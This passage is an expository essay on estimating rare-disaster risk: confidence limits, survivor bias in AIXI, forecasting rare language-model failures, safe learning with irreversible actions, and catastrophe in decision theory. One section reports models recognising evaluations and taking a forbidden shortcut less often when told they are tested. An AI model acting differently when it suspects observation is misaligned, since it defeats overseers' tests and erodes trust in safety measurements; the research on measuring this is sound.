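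If the hazard is at the upper limit, the system has a 5% chance of surviving the next 10,000 steps, the same chance it had of surviving the first 10,000. So the record is compatible, at the usual standard of evidence, with a 95% chance of disaster during the next 10,000 steps.

Another way to use the record is to start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible hazards, and update it. With a uniform prior, which treats all hazards from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of n clean steps is the average of (1 − h)^n, or 1/(n + 1). The chance that 10,000 clean steps follow the first 10,000 is then

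> (1/20,001) / (1/10,001) = 10,001/20,001 ≈ 50%.

So the first method says the chance of disaster could be as high as 95%, while the second puts it at 50%. The prior accounts for almost none of this difference, because someone who starts with a uniform prior is also 95% sure, after updating, that the hazard is below about 3 in 10,000. The 50% is an average over all the hazards that remain plausible, most of which are well below 3 in 10,000, while the 95% is the chance of disaster if the hazard is about 3 in 10,000.

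The confidence limit needs no prior. Whatever the true hazard, a tester who follows this procedure will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. But the limit doesn't give the probability that the system will fail. Getting that probability requires choosing a prior, and the uniform prior is odd for a system that engineers have tried to make safe, because before any testing it gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the hazard is below 1 in 10,000.

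For the chance that the disaster *ever* happens, the prior matters far more than the record. The table shows three people who see the same 10,000 clean steps:

| Prior | Disaster in the next 10,000 steps | Disaster ever |
|---|---|---|
| uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| half on exactly zero, half uniform | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| half on exactly zero, half spread evenly over the powers of ten from 10^−12 to 1 | 1.5% | 39% |

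The first person gave no weight to the hazard being exactly zero, and so expects the disaster eventually, however long the clean record grows. Their estimate of the hazard after n clean steps is 1/(n + 2), which falls so slowly that its sum over all n is infinite. The second person thought any real hazard would probably be large enough to show up within 10,000 steps, and so takes the clean record as strong evidence that there is no hazard. The third took hazards of one in a billion seriously, and 10,000 clean steps are hardly any evidence against hazards that small.

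None of these priors seems obviously unreasonable to me, so there is good reason to distrust any single figure for the chance of eventual disaster. Figures for a fixed period are more robust, but they require a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster in the next 10,000 steps is below 1%, a tester needs about 3 million clean steps. With the uniform prior, about a million clean steps would be enough to bring the estimated chance down to 1%.

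All these calculations assume the hazard stays constant. If a machine wears out, or if a system takes on harder tasks once it has proved reliable, its early record will make the later steps look safer than they are.

### The survivor effect

The tester would have seen a disaster if one had happened, but an agent that dies in the disaster can't learn from it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) work out how this affects AIXI's beliefs. They interpret semimeasure loss, the probability left over when a hypothesis stops predicting, as the chance that the agent dies at that step.

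For each risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe twin, which has the same relative chances of each observation but no chance of death. Suppose the risky environment has a 0.0001 chance of killing the agent at each step. If the agent survives a step, its observation was 0.9999 times as likely in the risky environment as in the twin, so AIXI multiplies the odds of the risky environment, relative to the twin, by 0.9999. Only the agent's death could raise these odds. After 10,000 steps of survival, they have fallen to 37% of their starting value, and after 100,000, to 0.005%.

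Martin and colleagues prove that as long as the agent survives, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. The estimate becomes correct if the environment is safe, but it also goes to zero if the true chance is always 0.0001, even though the agent will eventually die with probability one. The proof for risky environments uses AIXI's prior, which gives more weight to simpler environments, and assumes that the true environment is computable. No program can compute this prior, so no one can build AIXI, and the result applies to an ideal reasoner rather than to any existing system.

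The estimate goes to zero only for actions the agent takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, which means certain death. AIXI never jumps. The environment where jumping is fatal and the otherwise identical one where it is safe therefore predict the same observations, so their relative odds never change, and the agent can keep believing that a jump would kill it. In the running example, an agent that proceeded and survived would become wrongly confident that proceeding is safe, while an agent that stopped at once would still consider it dangerous.

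The rewards determine how the estimate affects behaviour. Martin and colleagues show that, for this kind of agent, dying is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If the agent knows its environment and no reward is negative, it avoids certain death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that all rewards lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. A surviving AIXI that no longer expects to die would ignore death in both cases.

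Outside observers can make a similar mistake if they see only the survivors' records. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each run for up to 10,000 steps, with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step. About 632 will meet the disaster and 368 will not. The survivors' records contain 3.68 million steps without a disaster, so the rule of three puts the hazard below 1 in a million per step, which is less than a hundredth of its true value.

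The calculation goes wrong because only clean records can reach the collector, whatever the hazard is, so a clean record is no evidence about the hazard. To fix this, the collector has to find out how many copies started. The 1,000 copies ran for about 6.3 million steps in total and had 632 disasters, which gives the correct hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step.

### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

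It is easier to estimate the chance of disaster from a clean record if we can also see near misses. We can with language models, because a language model's output is drawn at random from a distribution, and a tester can measure the chance of a harmful output even if none has appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to forecast failures among many more queries than were tested.

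Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Most queries have a tiny p, and most of the risk often comes from the few with the largest. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer queries.

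Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of about 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of about 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 2/3. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase does the same:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 |
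| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 0.065 |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the worst of a million queries is forecast to fail about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used test sets of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than checking every possible answer.

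The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method made them in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, made them in 72%.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. This chance equals 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − p), the same formula as for the hazards above, with queries in place of steps. It can be high even if every p is low. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

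The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or adapt their attacks to the model. They also made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, while a widely used model may answer billions.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the assumption can fail even when the source stays the same. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are unrelated to its scores on these rare ones, fitting a line to the common scores will not predict the rare ones.

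Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues' figure of 34% came from queries that one model had written from a single instruction, which were probably more alike than real prompts. I therefore expect the method to underestimate more often in actual use than in the original experiments.

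They fix this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the first set matches the worst scores in the second. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model had not seen in training. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

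Other researchers try to observe the rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make an unsafe version of a model that produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for how much more likely those answers have become. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but concentrate on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. Both methods need far fewer samples than waiting for failures to occur, but testers still have to work out which unusual prompts to try.

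### When the model suspects a test

A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the system behaves differently during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of the tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

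Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 400 of 10,000 clean test steps are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on the hazard rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 75 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit. But a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way, so we can't work out from the 96% how much evidence is lost.

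Some evidence suggests that behaviour does change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task that gave it an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice told the model in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

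Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced one of its choices. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the influence was or whether it made the model look safer. Without such an estimate, we can't correct the audit's failure rates for this influence.

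One way around the problem is to build tests from real conversations. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model suspected it was being tested about as rarely as it did in real use. The researchers measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared them with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

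Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. Assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall, but the simulation did better for most of the rates that changed by half or more. The largest error was for one kind of cheating, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real tools, which engineers may be able to fix.

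The number of conversations sets a harder limit. The researchers estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. A failure slightly rarer than that could go undetected and still happen almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

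## Learning a policy when mistakes cannot be undone

A failure too rare to show up in testing can also be a problem for an agent that learns by trial and error. If an action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the agent can try it thousands of times and see nothing wrong. The agent can ignore a hazard that small and still do almost as well as possible if the penalty is discounted, but if the penalty is fixed, it may eventually incur the full penalty.

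### Learnable payoffs

Yang and colleagues describe learning in two phases. In the first, the agent acts in an environment with finitely many states and actions, without knowing the transition probabilities. It can return to the starting state at any time. After a certain number of steps, called samples, it must choose a policy.

A payoff is *PAC-learnable* (short for "probably approximately correct") if some number of samples, fixed in advance, is always enough to choose, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected payoff is within ε of the best possible. This number may depend on ε, δ, and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

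Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous payoff is learnable. The proof replaces the endless problem with a finite one:

1. Choose a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have payoffs within ε/3 of each other.
2. For each prefix of length H, pick one continuation, and give every history with that prefix the payoff of the continuation we picked. This new payoff is within ε/3 of the original, and nothing after step H affects it.
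3. Treat each prefix as a state of a larger environment. The reward is 0 until step H, when the agent receives the new payoff.
4. Run an existing algorithm for problems with a finite horizon until its policy is within ε/3 of the best for the new payoff.

The policy loses up to ε/3 in the last step, and up to ε/3 each time we switch between the two payoffs, so it is within ε of the best. (The published proof allows for only two errors of ε/2, but the correction changes only the constants.)

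The number of samples is finite but may be enormous. With the discounted penalty, the first 697 steps determine the payoff to within 1. If each step has two possible actions and two possible observations, there are more than 10^419 prefixes that long. The running example needs far fewer states, because only the step number and whether the agent is still proceeding matter. A payoff that depends on the past in more complicated ways may not allow such a reduction in states.

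Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a payoff that is 0 for the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other sequence. The payoff is discontinuous at that sequence, but an agent with finite memory in an environment with finitely many states produces that sequence with probability 0. Every such policy therefore has value 1, and there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no payoff in practical use that is learnable for a reason like this. A fixed disaster penalty is not, because it can give very different values to policies that look the same in any number of samples.

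### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has two buttons and must press one at every step. One is harmless, and the other has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster each time it is pressed. The agent doesn't know which is which. Its payoff is 1 if the disaster never happens and 0 if it does. Pressing the harmless button forever is worth 1, while pressing the risky one forever is worth 0 because the disaster eventually happens with probability 1.

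After 10,000 presses of the risky button, the chance of having seen a disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, neither button has caused a disaster, so the agent can only guess which one is risky.

Alternating between the buttons doesn't help. As long as no disaster happens, any policy presses at least one button infinitely often, and if that is the risky one, the policy is worth 0. A policy's values under the two possible arrangements of the buttons add up to at most 1, so no policy can be within 0.1 of the best value under both.

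We can turn this into a minimum number of samples. Let p be the chance of a disaster at each press of the risky button. The agent sees no disaster in N samples with probability at least (1 − p)^N, and it then has at least a 50% chance of choosing a bad policy under one of the two arrangements. To keep its overall chance of failure at or below δ, it needs

> N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance of disaster per press | Samples needed for at most a 5% chance of failure |
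|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 2,300 |
| 1 in a million | at least 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | at least 2.3 billion |

Any number of samples we fix in advance is too few if p is small enough, so the payoff is not learnable. This is because the long-run value jumps at zero hazard, from 1 when p is zero to 0 for any positive p, however small.

Suppose instead that the penalty for a disaster is 1,000 × 0.99^t. The expected penalty from pressing the risky button forever then exceeds 1 only if p is above about 1 in 100,000, and a button that dangerous has a 95% chance of causing a disaster within 300,000 presses. So 300,000 presses of each button are enough for an accuracy of 1, whatever p is, because any hazard that the agent is likely to miss has an expected penalty of less than about 1.

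### Temporal-logic objectives

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a similar pair of environments to show which conditions in linear temporal logic (LTL) are learnable. LTL is a formal language for conditions on endless histories, such as "the robot always stays upright" or "the car eventually reaches the goal". The agent tries to maximise the probability of meeting the condition. The paper proves that a condition is learnable if and only if, for some fixed number N, the first N steps of any history determine whether the condition is met.

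"Stay safe for 100 steps" passes this test, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" fail it. If the payoff is 1 when a condition is met and 0 otherwise, the learnable conditions are exactly those with continuous payoffs, so the exceptions to the 2023 theorem don't arise here. The negative result doesn't depend on how strictly we define efficient learning. The 2021 definition requires the number of samples to grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but the lower bound rules out any number that doesn't depend on p.

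The proof extends the argument from one condition to all of them by using histories that end in a repeating loop. In one pattern, repeating the loop forever meets the condition, but leaving it after any number of rounds could still lead to a violation. For "always stay safe", the loop is a single safe step, as in the continuity test, where a disaster followed n safe steps for larger and larger n. In the reverse pattern, repeating the loop forever violates the condition, but leaving it could still lead to success. Every condition that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps has at least one of these patterns, and each pattern provides a pair of environments that the agent can't reliably tell apart.

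Yang and colleagues also ran 15 existing algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of turning an LTL condition into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. In the main experiment, the agent had to reach a goal state. One action led there with probability p at each attempt, and the other led to a dead end with the same probability. They tried five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes, from 10 to 100,000. They repeated each run until they knew, to within a standard deviation of 0.01, how often the algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best.

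For each p, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew. But the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. By the formula above, any algorithm needs at least 16 samples to reach 90% when p is 0.1, and at least 1,609 when p is 0.001. A grid world with traps gave similar results. All the experiments used "eventually reach" conditions, so the evidence about "always stay safe" comes from the proof. The proof also shows that no algorithm can avoid the steep rise in samples, which testing 15 existing algorithms can't establish.

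### Knowledge that makes learning possible

The impossibility result applies when one number of samples must be enough for every environment. If the agent knows something about its environment in advance, that knowledge may rule out the worst cases.

Suppose the agent knows that every possible outcome of a step has a probability of at least one in a million. About 3 million presses without a disaster are then enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a button is harmless. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that relies on such a minimum, and another that needs to know how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. Either figure may be hard to justify for a system that nobody has observed for long.

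If the agent stops after 10,000 presses, a hazard of one in a million per press adds at most 1% to the chance of disaster. For an accuracy of 0.01, the agent can ignore hazards smaller than this, and about 3 million trial presses of each button are again enough.

In the running example, an agent that knows stopping is safe can always stop at step 459 and give up less than 1 in later earnings. It only has to learn about the first 459 steps, so it can learn a good policy even when the penalty is fixed and the hazard is unknown. In the two-button problem, the agent doesn't know of any safe action.

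Without any of this knowledge, an algorithm can still report how good its policy is guaranteed to be, given the samples so far. Yang and colleagues cite a method that does this for "eventually reach" conditions, but the reported margin of error may be 1, which is uninformative because a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

### When the agent can't start again

So far, the agent has been able to return to the starting state after a disaster. If each press of the risky button has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, 3 million presses cause three disasters on average. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but an agent in the real world may not survive the first one.

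A continuous payoff doesn't remove this difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, starting from the first step, and the discount factor is 0.99, the two outcomes are worth 100 and 0. This payoff is continuous, and an agent that can reset needs only one trial to learn the best policy. Without resets, its first choice is permanent, and no policy can guarantee an expected payoff above 50.

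Some theories of learning avoid the problem by judging the agent only on what it does from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because no action available there would be better. A stricter standard requires the agent to approach the best policy in every environment, but *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites an earlier proof that any agent meeting this standard must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

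### Asking for help

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it if it can ask someone who knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor. At each step the agent observes its situation, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do.

Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent's objective is the product of these chances over T steps, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes these chances, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

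The usual standard in learning theory is that the average loss per step should go to zero as T grows. For catastrophes this is too weak. The table shows the chance of getting through T steps if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a constant extra risk at each step:

| Extra risk per step | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
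| 1/(T√T) | 99% | 99.9% |

The average risk goes to zero in all three rows, but the total risk goes to zero only in the last. Plaut and colleagues require both the total risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

The main assumption is *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Suppose the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance d from its own. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs by at most L × d, for some constant L, from its chance if it copied what the mentor would do in its actual situation. This is also a continuity condition, but it applies to situations instead of histories.

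Even so, an agent that rarely asks may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk. The other's risk of catastrophe rises from 0 at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the next.

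If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections remain without advice. In those sections it will choose wrongly about half the time, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 at each wrong choice. These risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of questions goes to zero, the worst-case gap between the mentor and the agent approaches 1 as T grows.

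The positive result needs a limit on how erratic the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible. The agent then combines two methods:

- It gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. This limits the number of mistakes.
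- It asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended the action it is considering in a similar situation. This limits the cost of each mistake.

With both methods, the extra chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as T grows. The agent doesn't need to know L, but its settings depend on T, because on a longer mission it must require a closer match before treating a situation as familiar. The guarantee therefore applies to a mission of known length, and doesn't ensure that an agent running forever will probably avoid the disaster. It also limits only the risk added to the mentor's own, so an agent that perfectly copies a careless mentor runs the same risks as the mentor.

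### Earning rewards without resets

The 2024 paper did not settle whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. The 2025 follow-up proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. The follow-up compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent earns 1 less than the mentor at almost every step.

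The proof shows that the agent from the 2024 model, with suitable settings, already does well by this measure. The agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The guarantee against catastrophe limits both losses. If R is the bound on the total extra risk in the 2024 model, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward over T steps. Since R goes to zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step.

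Progress can be very slow, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on the average loss and on the share of questions both shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation. No existing detector can do this, and an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help when it needs it.

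### Doing nothing, and avoiding novelty

A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, instead let the agent do nothing for one step, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows one kind of situation where acting is beneficial, and the expected reward from acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. If L is 10, the expected loss from acting at a distance of 3 is therefore less than 30.

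The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. The region is larger for longer missions, because the agent can then tolerate more loss while learning. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss relative to the best choices goes to zero.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution can mean missing rewards. Suppose that in a mission of T steps, every situation is at distance T from the familiar one. Acting might always earn 1, or it might lose almost L × T. An agent that never acts may miss a total reward of T, but acting even once may lose about as much. The agent can't learn which is true without acting, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. Their agent also continues after a large loss, unlike an agent for which a disaster ends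 the process.

Ebtekar and Cohen use mentors again, but drop the assumption that similar situations have similar risks. Their agent is a version of AIXI. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards as low as −L possible, for some large L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it could gain only a little by trying something new, but could lose a great deal. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step, L is 1,000, and a new scheme would pay 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance of leading to −1,000 per step forever. The scheme's expected reward is −0.001 per step, which is less than 0.9, so the agent doesn't try it.

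A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times, so the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε) for any ε > 0.

The random takeovers become rare only after a very long time. With the settings in the theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts alone for only about 100 steps between takeovers. Mentors are therefore in control about 70% of the time. Their share is still 26% around step one billion and falls to about 4% around step one trillion.

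Ebtekar and Cohen must also distinguish finite from endless safety. An agent like AIXI may take longer than any computable function can describe to become confident that *all* future rewards will be non-negative, but it usually becomes confident about the *near* future much sooner. Because the agent discounts later rewards, confidence about the near future is enough to keep its expected value above −1 most of the time.

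The safety guarantee is that the agent, when acting on its own, won't cause any event that a short program can recognise and no mentor has ever caused. It doesn't cover harms that take a long program to recognise, or harms that a mentor has already caused. Like AIXI, the agent cannot be computed exactly.

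## Setting how bad the disaster is compared with everything else

A penalty of 1,000 means something only in comparison with the earnings, which start at 1 per step. One way to choose the number is to ask what chance of disaster would be worth accepting for a gain of 1. Suppose an agent can keep what it has, worth 0, or take a gamble that gains 1 if all goes well and loses 1,000 if the disaster strikes. With a chance q of disaster, the gamble is worth

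> (1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000,

which is positive when q is below 1 in 1,001. We can also work backwards. Someone who would take the gamble at any chance below 1 in a million, but no higher, has in effect set the penalty at 999,999.

In the running example, with its hazard of 1 in 10,000, the penalty determines how long the agent should proceed:

| Penalty | Gamble for a gain of 1 is worth taking below | Steps before stopping |
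|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 230 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,001 | 69 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 20,001 | 0 |

### Continuity in histories and continuity in probabilities

This method relies on the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B is exactly as good as a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. An agent that maximises an expected payoff always satisfies the axiom if the payoffs are finite, because some weighted average of the payoffs of A and C equals the payoff of B.

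A fixed penalty therefore satisfies the axiom, however large it is, even though the payoff is discontinuous in histories. The reverse combination is also possible. As Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, points out, someone may rank certain outcomes by a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, and still violate the axiom when ranking lotteries. All four combinations occur:

| | Satisfies the axiom | Violates the axiom |
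|---|---|---|
| **Continuous in histories** | A rocket can explode only at step 50, at a cost of 1,000. The agent maximises its expected payoff. | The rocket is the same, but the agent minimises the chance of an explosion and uses earnings only to break ties. |
| **Discontinuous in histories** | The disaster can strike at any step, at a cost of 1,000. The agent maximises its expected payoff. | The disaster can strike at any step. The agent minimises the chance that it ever does and uses earnings only to break ties. |

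The rows differ in when the disaster can happen, and the columns in how the agent treats risk.

### When no chance is small enough

Many people reject the axiom for catastrophes. In one of Stefánsson's examples, B is a wonderful future for society, A is the same future plus one extra minute of happy life for one person, and C is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. It seems reasonable to refuse to risk C for that extra minute, however small the chance. Stefánsson calls this the anti-continuity judgement. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, also violates the axiom.

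A penalty must be infinite to express this judgement, but an infinite penalty gives every policy with any chance of disaster an expected payoff of minus infinity, so the agent is indifferent between a 1% chance and a 99% chance. Absolute priority avoids this problem because the agent compares the chances of disaster first and considers earnings only if those chances are equal. In the running example, the agent would stop at once even if the hazard were 1 in a trillion.

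But in practice two options rarely carry exactly the same risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that under absolute priority, even a tiny advantage on the more important dimension outweighs any loss on the other. If the agent can't eliminate the risk, it will give up everything it could earn to lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.999999%.

### Everyday risks

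People accept small chances of death all the time. Stefánsson gives the example of going back across a street to pick up a dropped £5 note. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this doesn't settle the matter, because someone who refused such risks might not be irrational. Stefánsson adds that the danger may not occur to people as they cross.

This reply supports a right to refuse small risks. Someone who builds absolute priority into an agent has to defend the stronger claim that the agent *should* refuse them.

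Repetition makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose a gamble earns $1 and carries a 1 in a billion chance of death. Someone who refuses it a million times gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing isn't. That answer may help a person who faces one choice, but not an agent whose payoff is defined over infinite histories, because that agent is choosing a policy.

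Everyday risks also differ from global ones in scale. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* compares a 2 in 100 million chance of death with a typical US citizen's yearly risk from sharks, which few people worry about. If a physics experiment had the same chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 160. The paper argues that if an experiment certain to kill 160 people would be unacceptable, so is this risk. This argument supports giving the disaster a very large penalty, but it gives no reason to reject the axiom.

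### From small losses to a disaster

The philosopher Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that we can't reject the axiom for disasters and leave everything else as it was. Consider a series of yearly incomes that falls from just over a million dollars to nothing, one dollar at a time. For any three neighbouring incomes, some lottery between the highest and the lowest seems as good as the middle one. Yet for someone near the top, no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin claimed that these judgements conflict if we accept two further principles:

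- **Transitivity:** if x is as good as y, and y is as good as z, then x is as good as z.
- **Substitution:** replacing a prize in a lottery with something equally good doesn't change the lottery's value.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof assumes expected utility theory, which already includes the continuity axiom. They give a better proof. Suppose five outcomes range from a (the best) to e (the worst), and each of b, c and d is as good as an even chance of its two neighbours.

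1. b is as good as an even chance of a or c.
2. Replace c with an even chance of b or d.
3. Replace d with an even chance of c or e.

So b is as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a, 1/4 of b, 1/8 of c and 1/8 of e. This lottery could result in e, the worst outcome, and its best outcome, a, is only slightly better than b. In a longer series, the chance of the worst outcome is smaller but never zero.

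One response is to give up substitution, which has known counterexamples. Someone who likes certainty may value a 90% chance of $3,000 at only $1,000, but still prefer a 45% chance of $3,000 to a 50% chance of $1,000. But such counterexamples depend on a wide gap between the prizes, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have a version of the proof that replaces each outcome only with a lottery between its neighbours. They reach the same conclusion without substitution by assuming that small trade-offs are acceptable between lotteries as well as between outcomes.

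They therefore suspect that the small trade-offs fail somewhere in the series. At some point, losing a dollar turns a satisfactory income into an unsatisfactory one, and someone might refuse to risk crossing that line for the chance of gaining a dollar. The line is vague, so no particular dollar seems to matter, just as removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Someone can then consistently refuse extreme risks, but only by also refusing an ordinary gamble over one dollar, as Temkin's argument suggests they must.

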